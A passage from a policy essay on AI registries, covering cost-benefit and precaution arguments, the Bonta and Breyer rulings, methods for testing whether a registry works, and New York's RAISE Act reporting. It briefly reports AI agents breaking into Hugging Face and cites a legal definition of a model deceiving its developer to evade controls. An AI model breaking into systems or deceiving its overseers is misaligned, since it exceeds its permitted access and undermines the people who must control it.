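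So the argument needs a limit from somewhere else. Considering the value of information provides part of that limit, because officials must then explain what they would decide differently if they had the information and whether they could learn the same thing from less data. Registering thirty large models is far easier to justify on these grounds than storing a billion conversations. But some sensitive data would be very informative, and only a separate concern for the people it describes can keep the state from collecting it.

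### Precaution, reversibility and expiry dates

Another reason to act early is precaution. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Supporters of AI regulation apply the same idea to catastrophic risks from AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, reject it. They say that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of such risks, and that policymakers shouldn't act on speculative estimates.

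Precaution answers only half of the objection to registration. It justifies acting without knowing q or L, the size of the danger, but it doesn't supply s, the share of the danger that registration would remove. If s is zero, registration has no benefit, however large the danger. Someone who isn't sure whether a mushroom is poisonous has a good reason not to eat it, but that uncertainty is no reason to take a pill that may not be an antidote. The Rio Declaration likewise applies precaution only to "cost-effective" measures, which must remove some of the danger. A government acting on precaution must also consider the harm that a registry might do, since it can make officials complacent or give thieves a list of valuable sites.

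Precaution is more persuasive when a government can reverse the measure but not the effects of waiting. A duty to register is easy to repeal, as the American repeal in January 2025 showed. But companies don't get back the money they spent on compliance, and nobody can recall registration data that a thief has copied. These are good reasons to begin by collecting only information that would do little damage if it leaked.

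The effects of waiting depend on what the government wants to register. It can collect the names of large developers next year almost as well as this year, because those developers will still be there. But a chip registry misses the chips sold before it opens. If officials think they might want one in 2030, they have a reason to make sure sales records are kept now, even if they are unsure whether the registry would work. They could ask manufacturers to preserve the records without yet sending them to anyone, which would be cheaper and easier to reverse than opening a registry.

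A legislature can also make the duty expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Suppose they think a registry has a one in five chance of working. It would prevent $100 million of harm a year if it works and none if it doesn't, and it would cost $50 million a year either way. A permanent duty has an expected loss of $30 million a year, so they should reject it.

A three-year trial has an expected loss of $90 million. If the legislature then keeps the registry only if it has worked, there is a one in five chance of gaining $50 million in every later year, or $10 million a year on average. These expected gains cover the loss after nine more years. An expiry date can therefore justify a scheme that would have an expected loss as a permanent law. In this example it only narrowly does so, and only if the legislature expects to still need the registry twelve years after it began.

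This argument depends on the trial showing whether the registry works. With few developers and few violations, three years could easily pass without a case, and legislators would then have to renew or abolish the registry without knowing whether it works. Before it opens, they would have to decide which results would count as evidence for or against it, and plan how to collect them.

Politicians may also renew a law out of habit. Congress gave several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date at the end of 2005, then extended them repeatedly until some lapsed in 2020. By the time an AI registry was due to expire, it would have staff, a budget and a vendor, and legislators would not want to be blamed for an accident that happened soon after they abolished it. The duty to register would be harder to renew out of habit if it lapsed unless an independent report found specified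 benefits, although a legislature could always change that rule.

### The Supreme Court and California's charities

Judges have ruled on whether a state may collect information from everyone when it has little proof that collecting it helps catch anyone. Two of the most relevant rulings reached opposite conclusions.

Charities that raise money in California must register with the state's attorney general and renew each year, and about 60,000 do. The attorney general also demanded a copy of Schedule B, a tax document that lists the names and addresses of a charity's largest donors. The state said the lists helped it police fraud. Two non-profit groups refused to hand over complete lists and sued, saying that donors who feared reprisals would stop giving (Justia, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, 2021).

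According to the opinions on FindLaw, the trial court found that there was not "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting a donor list before an investigation had advanced the state's work. The attorney general had hardly enforced the requirement until 2010. The foundation that brought one of the cases also found nearly 2,000 confidential lists on the attorney general's public website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing one digit in a web address.

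The Supreme Court struck the requirement down by six votes to three. It applied a test called exacting scrutiny, under which a disclosure rule must be substantially related to an important public interest. The majority held that the rule must also be narrowly tailored to that interest, though it needn't be the least restrictive rule possible. California had an important interest in preventing fraud. But it could demand a list from a suspected charity by subpoena or audit letter, so it had to show why it needed lists from every charity. Its officials hadn't considered those alternatives. The majority concluded that the state mainly wanted convenience, which can't justify burdening people's freedom to associate.

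Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, read the same record differently. One head of the unit that investigates charities had testified that she used the lists "all the time" when deciding whether to pursue a complaint. The unit received up to 100 complaints a month and couldn't audit every charity involved. A subpoena took time and warned the suspect, and staff had seen charities destroy or invent records after being warned. Sotomayor also thought the amount of proof required should depend on the burden, and that a modest showing should have been enough because the filings were confidential and most donors wouldn't mind.

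Her point about warnings matters for AI because a developer that learns of an investigation can delete a model or move it abroad much faster than a charity can rebuild its accounts. Advance filing gives the authority a record that the developer can't alter afterwards. But the majority wanted evidence that such warnings had been a real problem, and the state's witnesses hadn't convinced the trial court.

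The Court struck down only the requirement to file one sensitive attachment to the tax form, which the state had failed to justify. California's charities still have to register, renew their registration and file the rest of the form.

### The European court and Germany's SIM cards

In *Breyer v. Germany* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered a German law that made telephone companies record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who bought a prepaid SIM card. The companies kept the records, and police, intelligence services and several other authorities could search them through a central agency. Two customers complained that this violated their right to respect for private life. They argued that no empirical evidence showed that registration had reduced crime, and that anyone could avoid it with a false name or a foreign card.

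They were right about the false names. According to the judgment, reproduced in the legal database BAILII, Germany didn't require companies to check customers' identity documents until 2016, when legislators added the rule because false entries had become a "mass phenomenon". The records had been no help in many investigations. The court was judging the earlier law, which didn't require the check.

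The court nevertheless upheld the law by six votes to one. It accepted that registration makes investigations much simpler and faster, and so can help prevent crime, without asking for proof that crime had fallen. It also held that a law's overall usefulness isn't called into question because people can evade it. The court left Germany some freedom to choose because European states disagreed about the measure, with 15 of the 34 surveyed having a similar one.

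The court was this lenient because it thought the intrusion was small. The records showed who held a number, but not whom the person had called, when, or from where. The law also required companies to delete a customer's details at the end of the year after the contract ended, required authorities to have a separate legal basis for each request, and allowed independent data protection officials to inspect a log of the searches.

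Judge Ranzoni, the dissenter, doubted that these limits protected anyone. Authorities consulted about 35 million sets of data in 2015, far more than the data protection officials could review. Each authority decided for itself whether it needed the data, and the customer never found out. He also objected that a name and number can lead to more sensitive records, since police can use them to link every call to a person. Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, thinks the court picked the European Union case law that suited it but was right to call the intrusion limited.

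In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice considered laws that made companies keep everyone's call and location records, which reveal more than names and addresses do. It accepted that fighting serious crime might depend heavily on modern investigative techniques, but held that this couldn't justify keeping such records about the whole population. Even good evidence that the records were useful wouldn't have been enough. Since a plausible purpose was enough for names and addresses, the proof that a state needs in Europe depends on what it collects.

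### How far the rulings apply to AI developers

The two courts disagreed about proof, but they also had different facts before them. German authorities consulted 26.6 million sets of phone customers' data in 2008, while California could hardly point to a use of its donor lists. One search can return many sets of data, and the figure doesn't measure crimes solved, but use on that scale would probably have persuaded the American judges that the records were part of real investigations. The European court, which gives great weight to safeguards, might have been much less forgiving of California's registry, whose files anyone could open by changing a digit in the web address.

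Both cases involved personal information. A donor to an unpopular cause may receive threats, and police can use a phone number to look into someone's private life. A filing that reports 2 × 10^26 training operations reveals nothing about anyone's beliefs or friends. American courts have long given the government more room to question companies than individuals. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld an order requiring a company to report on its own compliance, and said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. An AI registry has a purpose close to that. The European court has extended some protection of private life to companies' offices, but a company has no private life in the sense that mattered in Breyer.

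The reach of Bonta is also unclear. Only three justices endorsed the part of the opinion about which general standard applies, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Sotomayor suggested that the ruling could affect disclosure rules well beyond charities, including those on campaign contributions, as Howe (2021) reports in *Divided court invalidates California donor-disclosure rules*. An AI company could cite her warning in a lawsuit, but it would still have to explain which freedom the registration form restricts. It might argue that the state is compelling it to speak, but that argument is stronger against a duty to publish opinions about risk than against a duty to report facts confidentially.

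The law does protect some company interests, above all trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay if it discloses them after promising not to. The ruling limits what a registry may do with architecture and training data after collecting them, but it doesn't require the state to prove beforehand that the registry detects violations.

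The reasoning about individuals becomes relevant again when a registry names them. New York's form lists people who own 5% or more of a private company. A registry of clusters with a threshold of sixteen chips would include some hobbyists and small research groups, and a registry of cloud customers would show who rents computing power and perhaps for what. An advocacy group that trained its own model might object to telling the government who paid for it, and its objection would closely resemble the one that won in Bonta. A law that collected users' conversations would be closer to collecting the call and location records that the EU court protected.

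In most cases, judges won't make a government prove that AI registration works before it begins. That leaves the burden with legislators, who can choose to ask California's questions. Has anyone used the filings the office already has? Could the office get the same facts by asking only the companies it suspects? The second question is easy to answer for incident investigations, where officials already know the company. It is harder to answer for hidden work, because officials can't subpoena a developer they have never heard of, although such a developer wouldn't have filed in advance either.

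### Where the standards agree and where they conflict

No standard supports a registry that officials don't use, because it prevents no harm, changes no decision and produces no evidence that anyone reads. The American court rejected a demand of this kind, and the European court upheld the registry it reviewed because it thought investigators benefited from it. A legislature can therefore meet much of every standard by naming who will read the filings and what decisions they will use them to make.

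A registry is also easier to justify under all the standards if it collects little information and protects it well. A short, secure filing lowers the cost in the break-even calculation, makes the duty easier to reverse, and reduces the intrusion that a court has to weigh. The standards are less consistent on how much alternatives to a registry matter. If officials can get the same facts in a less burdensome way, the information has no extra value and the American test counts against the registry. The European judges heard the argument that police could identify phone users by other means, but didn't treat it as decisive.

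These tests can give different answers about the same requirement. A list of developers' names would easily pass the European test, and it costs so little that break-even analysis can't easily rule it out, but its value as information is close to zero if officials already know the names. Detailed filings on compute and security cost more to check. They could be very valuable to a government that is considering new rules, but they are worth nothing by the same measure to one that has ruled them out. Casper and colleagues would still want the filings, because researchers, courts and later governments could learn from them.

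When a catastrophe is unlikely, the case for registration depends on how an official weighs the risk. An official who uses the most likely estimate of harm will often reject registration. One who uses the average across possible outcomes may accept it, and one who reasons from precaution will accept it as long as the registry has some chance of helping. More filings won't settle that disagreement soon, because a decade without a catastrophe would be consistent with both accepting and rejecting registration.

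The standards differ in another way on chip records. Break-even analysis can't justify collecting them without a figure for s, but more chips go untracked every month, so a government that waits for the figure may end up with a less effective registry than the one it was trying to evaluate. On users' conversations, the standards conflict outright. These conversations might reveal more about the dangers of AI than any other filing, and a calculation that counted only prevented harm could favour collecting them. But the European cases suggest that a court would not allow it, even if the government could prove that the conversations were useful.

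## Which results would show that a registry works

A legislature that sets up a registry for a three-year trial has to decide beforehand which results would show that it works. Otherwise supporters can cite whichever figure rose, such as the number of filings, which nearly always rises.

New York City's experience suggests that the number of entries in a registry can mean little. The city's March 2026 list of the algorithmic tools its agencies use was its longest yet. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, more than three years after the period his first audit covered. The city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, so the list may have grown because they reported more fully or only because they bought more AI.

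### A measure for each promise

Supporters say a registry will provide visibility, traceability, detection and deterrence, but it could provide one without the others. For each promise, the table lists something an outsider could check. The failure criteria are suggestions, and a legislature could reasonably set stricter ones.

| Promise and measure | Baseline | Data source | Result that counts as failure | How someone could game it |
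|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility: coverage | Share of developers or clusters the authority knew before the duty | Separate survey, matched with the registry | The authority knows no larger a share than before | Narrow the definition of who must file |
| Visibility: accuracy on audit | Outsiders' estimates of the same figures | Random audits against logs and invoices | Filings are no closer to the truth than the estimates | Audit only addresses and other easy items |
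| Visibility: decisions changed by a filing | What officials planned before reading it | Dated log, checked by an outsider | No decision changes in three years | Credit filings for decisions already made |
| Traceability: time from an incident to the developer and hardware | The same search without the registry | Drills and real incidents | The registry saves no time | Rehearse, or trace only famous companies |
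| Detection: undeclared activity found through the registry and not already known | The same staff working without it | Case files and tests with hidden clusters | Staff find no more with it than without it | Count late filings by known companies |
| Deterrence: fall in estimated undeclared activity | An estimate from before the duty | The same survey, repeated | No fall beyond the margin of error | Change the survey or raise the threshold |

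The authority has to collect most of the baselines before the registry opens. For coverage, officials can list every company they expect to register and give the list to an auditor. They learn that a company exists only when one that isn't on the list files. The list might take a day to write. Without it, officials will have to rely on memory to say which companies they already knew about, and people tend to remember having known things all along.

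The accuracy of a registry's entries must also be compared with what outsiders already know. A correct postal address would add little. Outsiders estimate that GPT-4.5's training compute was between 3 × 10^26 and 6 × 10^26 operations. The 2024 design for a model registry requires a figure accurate to within 10%, and a figure that met this requirement would clearly improve on the outside estimate.

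To measure whether filings change decisions, officials would record their plans before opening a batch, such as a plan not to inspect a certain company this year. After reading the filings, they would record whether their plans changed and which filing was responsible. An official who wants the registry to look useful could record a foolish plan and then abandon it, so someone outside the office should read these records.

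McKernon and colleagues also expect a registry to help governments forecast AI development more accurately, which is unusually easy to test. Officials with access to the filings and forecasters with only public information could each predict, say, the compute used in the largest training run of the coming year. If the officials are no more accurate after several rounds, the filings haven't improved their forecasts, though they may still be useful for something else.

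It is hard to tell how much a registry contributed to a detection, because the first lead usually comes from elsewhere, such as an electricity company, and the registry only helps officials understand what that lead means. A case file can record the date and source of each lead, but someone still has to guess what would have happened without the registry.

A result can also be inconclusive because there were too few filings or incidents to learn from. The law should specify what happens then, since supporters will otherwise treat it as a reason to continue the registry and opponents as a reason to end it.

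### Why zero detections are ambiguous

A registry that finds no undeclared clusters in three years may have deterred every would-be violator, missed every violation, or had none to find. Finding none for another three years wouldn't show which of these happened.

If there are N hidden clusters and officials have a chance p of finding each, they will find N × p on average. From the number found, they can estimate this product but learn little about N or p separately. They would expect to find five clusters if 10 were hidden and they had a 50% chance of finding each, or if 100 were hidden and they had a 5% chance. A rise in discoveries isn't necessarily a success, since inspectors may have improved or more people may be cheating.

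Finding no hidden clusters is much more informative once officials have separately measured p, the chance that inspectors find any given hidden cluster. If there are N hidden clusters, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^N. If tests show that p is 30%, inspectors would miss all of nine hidden clusters only 4% of the time (0.7^9 ≈ 0.04), so officials who find none can be fairly confident that there are fewer than nine. If tests show that p is 5%, finding none is good evidence only against there being 59 or more.

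Even if officials establish that few computing clusters are hidden, they can't credit the registry unless they also know how many would have been hidden without it. An estimate from before registration became compulsory would help, although a fall since then could have other causes, such as cheaper chips abroad.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias and to publish the results. The city received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a company's blog post. That could mean that employers obeyed the law, or that applicants didn't know an automated tool had rejected them.

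For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices that New York City requires from employers using automated hiring tools. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, but the researchers couldn't say how many of the other employers had broken the law. An employer might have published nothing because it didn't use such a tool, or because it had decided that its tool had too little influence on hiring to count. Officials running an AI registry would have the same problem if a developer judged its own model to be just below a compute threshold.

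### Estimating the total from two lists

Officials can estimate how many AI models and how much computing power have gone undeclared if someone else looks for them independently. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has marks.

Suppose the registry contains 40 clusters. Researchers who haven't seen it search property records, satellite photographs and electricity connections, and they find 30 clusters. When officials compare the lists, 24 clusters are on both. The survey has therefore found 24 of the 40 registered clusters, or 60%. If it was equally good at finding unregistered ones, then its 30 clusters are 60% of all the clusters in the country, and the total is

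40 × 30 / 24 = 50

About 10 clusters are therefore unregistered. The survey found six of these, so inspectors can visit them. The remaining clusters, roughly four, are on neither list, so officials can estimate their number but don't know where they are.

The estimate is rough because the numbers are small. The two lists together contain 46 different clusters, so the total can't be lower than that, and a standard calculation puts the upper end of the 95% range at about 55. Between six and about fifteen clusters could therefore be unregistered. If the estimate of unregistered clusters fell from ten to six next year, officials couldn't claim that the registry had deterred anyone, because the change would be well within the margin of error.

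The method assumes that being on one list doesn't change a cluster's chance of being on the other. That is reasonable for fish, but someone who hides a cluster from the government will probably hide it from researchers too. Suppose another 20 clusters stand in unmarked warehouses rented by front companies, and neither list includes them. The registry still has 40 clusters, the researchers' list still has 30, and 24 are still on both, so the formula still gives a total of 50 when the true total is 70. The registry would therefore appear to cover 80% of clusters when it covers only 57%.

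Researchers cannot detect this error from the two lists alone, but they can show how much the answer depends on the assumption. The survey found six unregistered clusters. If that is 60% of all such clusters, there are 10 in total. If it is 30%, there are 20, and if it is only 10%, there are 60. An authority that published only the estimate of 10 would make its registry look much better than the evidence justifies.

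Mistakes in comparing the lists can push the estimate the other way. If a company registers a cluster under its own name and the survey records it under the landlord's, officials may count one cluster as two. If they miss four of the 24 matches for this reason, the estimated total rises from 50 to 60, and they will search for ten clusters that don't exist. Exact addresses or chip identifiers would prevent most of these errors. The survey must also use the registry's threshold, or it will include small clusters that didn't have to register.

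A third list, perhaps from customs records, lets statisticians check whether some lists overlap more than chance would explain. In 2014 Bernard Silverman, then chief scientific adviser to Britain's Home Office, used several lists from police, charities and others to estimate the number of victims of modern slavery. The lists named 2,744 potential victims, and he estimated a total of 10,000 to 13,000. Other statisticians have since argued that the method is unreliable with data of this kind. The best-hidden people can also be missing from every list.

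The method is of little use for frontier developers, because there are so few of them. If six developers register and a survey finds five, all of them registered, the formula gives a total of six (6 × 5 / 5). Whenever the survey finds no unregistered developers, the estimate equals the number registered, which implies that none are missing. But such a survey takes little work and would find a secret laboratory only if its existence had already leaked. The method suits computing clusters better, because there are more of them and they leave more records.

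### Testing the people who run the registry

Officials can measure how likely they are to find a violation by planting test violations and counting how many they catch. New York's state comptroller came close to doing this for Local Law 144. The city department that enforces the law had reviewed bias audits posted by 32 companies and flagged one problem. State auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems that the department had missed, according to a company's blog post. If all 17 were real, the department had caught one of 18 problems, or about 6%.

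The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's complaint line. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the audit found the department handled incoming complaints inconsistently, so the total of two complaints in two years may reflect problems with the complaint line more than employers' conduct. The comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

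The auditors re-read the posted audits, which let them measure how well the department checked companies that had published something, but not how well it found companies that hadn't. According to the comptroller's newsletter, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), they did find that the department had trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor a bias audit. An AI registry would have the same trouble with a developer that doesn't file, so it needs separate tests for false filings and missing ones.

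Random audits are the natural way to test for false filings. The authority picks filings by lottery and compares them with training logs, cloud bills and chip purchases. If it audits only companies it already suspects, it will find many errors but learn little about the rest of the registry.

The best model for testing a registry comes from tax research. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues described a Danish experiment in which officials thoroughly audited about half of a random sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The taxpayers had hidden almost none of the income that employers and banks also reported to the government, but a substantial share of the income that no one else reported. An AI authority should therefore publish separate error rates for information that a third party can confirm, such as the number of chips a cloud company rented out, and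 for information that only the developer has, such as internal test results. A single average could hide serious errors in the second group.

The Danish officials also sent letters to randomly chosen taxpayers warning them of an audit, and those taxpayers then reported more income. An AI authority could send similar letters to randomly chosen cluster operators. If the operators who received a letter corrected their filings more often than those who didn't receive one, that would be direct evidence of deterrence, though only among operators whose address the authority already had.

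Planted errors are a cheaper test than audits. An inspector general writes test filings that contain known mistakes, such as a compute figure that is impossible with the hardware declared, and mixes them with genuine filings. If staff catch 6 of 20, their catch rate is about 30%, but with so few tests it could be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The planted errors need to resemble the lies a real developer would tell, since a regulator can raise its score by planting obvious ones. Officials also have to remove the test filings afterwards, or they will be counted in statistics as genuine.

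In 2007 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested controls on radioactive material by applying for a licence in the name of an invented company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a real licence within a month. The investigators made a similar application in a state that ran its own licensing, but withdrew it when officials there wanted to visit the premises. Two applications are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they were enough to show that the weakness was licensing companies without visiting them.

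Testing for missing filings takes more effort because the authority needs a real cluster that isn't on the registry. Building one would be expensive, so the inspector general could instead ask some operators for permission to remove their entries for a few months. One team of investigators would then search for undeclared clusters using the rest of the registry, and another team of equal size would search without it. The difference between their success rates would directly measure the registry's detection value.

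Suppose the inspector general removes 10 entries, and the first team finds five of the clusters while the second finds two. The measured detection value is 0.3, but a difference of three clusters could easily be luck. If the inspector general removed 40 entries and the teams found 20 and 8, the value would be the same, but luck would be an unlikely explanation. A country with only 50 registered clusters could hardly remove 40 at once, so it would have to spread the test over several years.

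The volunteers in such a test haven't tried to hide their clusters by, for example, bribing a customs officer or renting a warehouse under a false name. Investigators will probably find them more easily than they would find a real violator, so the success rates are best read as upper limits. If investigators can't find the volunteers' clusters, they have little hope of finding those that violators have hidden.

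Tracing drills would test whether a registry helps investigators find who is behind an attack. An inspector general gives two teams the evidence that a victim might have, such as an internet address and a few chip identifiers, and asks them who owns the hardware and who made the model. Only one team may use the registry. The drill should measure each team's accuracy as well as its speed, because a fast wrong answer could send the police to an innocent company. It should also include obscure companies and rented machines, because investigators can contact a well-known company such as OpenAI without a registry.

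National Law Review advises developers to simulate an incident before New York's law takes effect, to see whether their staff recognise that they may have to report it. A regulator could join these exercises and measure the time from the first sign of trouble inside the company to when an official knows what happened. In the break-ins of 2026, most of the delay occurred before any regulator was involved.

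### Comparing places with and without a registry

The hedge fund studies were persuasive because some managers had to register while others didn't. The United States seems to offer a similar comparison, since its 50 states are writing their own AI laws. Researchers could compare serious incidents or the quality of safety reports in New York, which has a registry, and in California, which relies on disclosure.

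Comparing New York with California can't show whether registration works, because the same few companies operate in both states. OpenAI, for example, trains the same models for both. If registration in New York made it more careful, Californians would benefit too. A researcher comparing the two states would therefore find no difference, whether registration had helped or achieved nothing.

The companies' other duties are also nearly the same. New York and California require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The remaining rules differ in several ways at once. New York requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours and California within 15 days, as The Paypers reports, and Illinois's audit requirement starts at the same time as New York's registry. If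 developers behave better in 2027, the cause could be the registry, the shorter deadline, the audits or a scandal that frightened the whole industry. Adding more states wouldn't help, since there would still be only a handful of companies to observe.

Comparing companies just above and just below New York's $500 million revenue threshold would avoid this problem, but very few developers are near it. Honigsberg made a similar comparison with 49 funds and still couldn't get a clear result.

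A registry of computing clusters should be easier to test than a registry of models because a data centre stays in one place. A government could randomly choose half of all cluster operators to register in the first year and have the rest register in the second. During the first year, inspectors would check both groups equally and compare how many chips were missing from their recorded locations. Operators in the second group might account for missing chips early because they knew they would soon have to register, which would make the registry look less effective than it was.

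Comparing countries can make a registry look more effective than it is. If Malaysia makes data centres disclose their chips and smugglers move to Thailand, the number of missing chips will fall in Malaysia and rise in Thailand. A simple comparison would count the same chips twice, once as a success in Malaysia and once as evidence of what happens without disclosure in Thailand. Researchers would have to add the two countries' totals to see whether smuggling had fallen overall.

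### Review clauses in existing laws

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to report to the European Parliament and the Council by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the April 2026 text on the Commission's *Article 112* page. The report must consider, among other things, whether supervision and governance need to become more effective. An evaluation of the whole Act is due a year later, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

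These clauses let the Commission decide what effective supervision means. It could publish how many models it designated without receiving a notification, how it first learned of each, and how many notifications arrived late. It could also satisfy them by describing only its staff and committees. The timing is reasonable, since by August 2028 the Commission will have had the power to fine model providers for two years. But it should start recording how it learns of each model now, because nobody will be able to reconstruct those details later.

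California's first figures are due earlier, in January 2027, when SB 53 requires the state's emergency services office to begin reporting, in anonymised, combined form, on the critical incidents it has reviewed. The attorney general must report in the same form on what employees of AI companies have disclosed under the law's whistleblower protections. Employees' reports are the kind of second source a registry needs, so it would be useful to know how many concern incidents the company hadn't reported, but the law doesn't require either office to make that comparison.

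### What New York could measure from 2027

New York's annual report will come from the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new body in the state's financial regulator, with the first due from 1 January 2028. Under the New York State Senate's text, the report must contain anonymised and combined information about the critical safety incidents DIGIT has reviewed, any developments relevant to the Act, and any changes to the law that DIGIT recommends. DIGIT may add whatever else it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, but must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

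The governor's announcement described the report as public, according to the local radio station WRFALP. The statute only requires DIGIT to send it to the governor and certain legislative leaders and committee members. It doesn't expressly require publication, so a later administration could stop publishing the report without changing the law. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, so outsiders will have no other way to check the totals.

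Those totals may well be zero, which will be hard to interpret. A critical safety incident under the Act is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls. Deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

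OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. If a similar break-in happened in 2027, the developer would have to report it only if the agents had deceived the developer in the way the Act describes, and its lawyers might argue that the agents hadn't. New York could therefore receive no incident reports in a year with several alarming break-ins.

DIGIT could still supply some useful measures in its first year from records it will already have. These will show when each developer registered, how many had to correct their entries, and whether DIGIT fined anyone. Current guidance gives large developers 30 days after each calendar quarter to send in their summaries of risks from internal use. The summaries for the first quarter of 2027 should therefore arrive by 30 April, and DIGIT can report how many came on time. It can also ring the three contacts that each developer names,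 without warning and outside office hours, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can answer a question. This would cost almost nothing and would test the part of the form most likely to matter in an emergency.

For the other measures, DIGIT would have to do things that the Act doesn't require. It could list the companies it expects to register before 1 January 2027, and afterwards publish how many registered companies were missing from the list. The number will probably be zero or close to it, but it would be a fair measure of what registration adds. DIGIT could also keep a log of decisions that a filing changed, and run tracing drills with the attorney general's new enforcement unit.

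Accuracy is a bigger gap, because a filing about names and owners contains little worth auditing. DIGIT could close it without a new statute. Under the Act, a disclosure statement must contain all the information DIGIT requires, and DIGIT may consider further reporting duties that would help safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for each model's training compute and audit a few of the figures at random. With perhaps a dozen registrants, it could audit all of them every two years, when they renew.

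DIGIT shouldn't be the only judge of its own work. The state comptroller's office showed with Local Law 144 that an outside auditor can check a regulator's reviews by repeating them. The office has criticised state agencies as well as the city. Route Fifty notes that it faulted them for lacking an effective framework for their use of AI.

Even if DIGIT were well audited, it could report nothing on deterrence and very little on detection. Its registry omits computing clusters and developers with revenue of $500 million or less, and no one has estimated how many of either operate in New York. DIGIT could commission a survey of both in 2027 and repeat it each year. The survey wouldn't find violations among smaller developers, because they have no duty to register, but it would give legislators a baseline if they later extended the duty.
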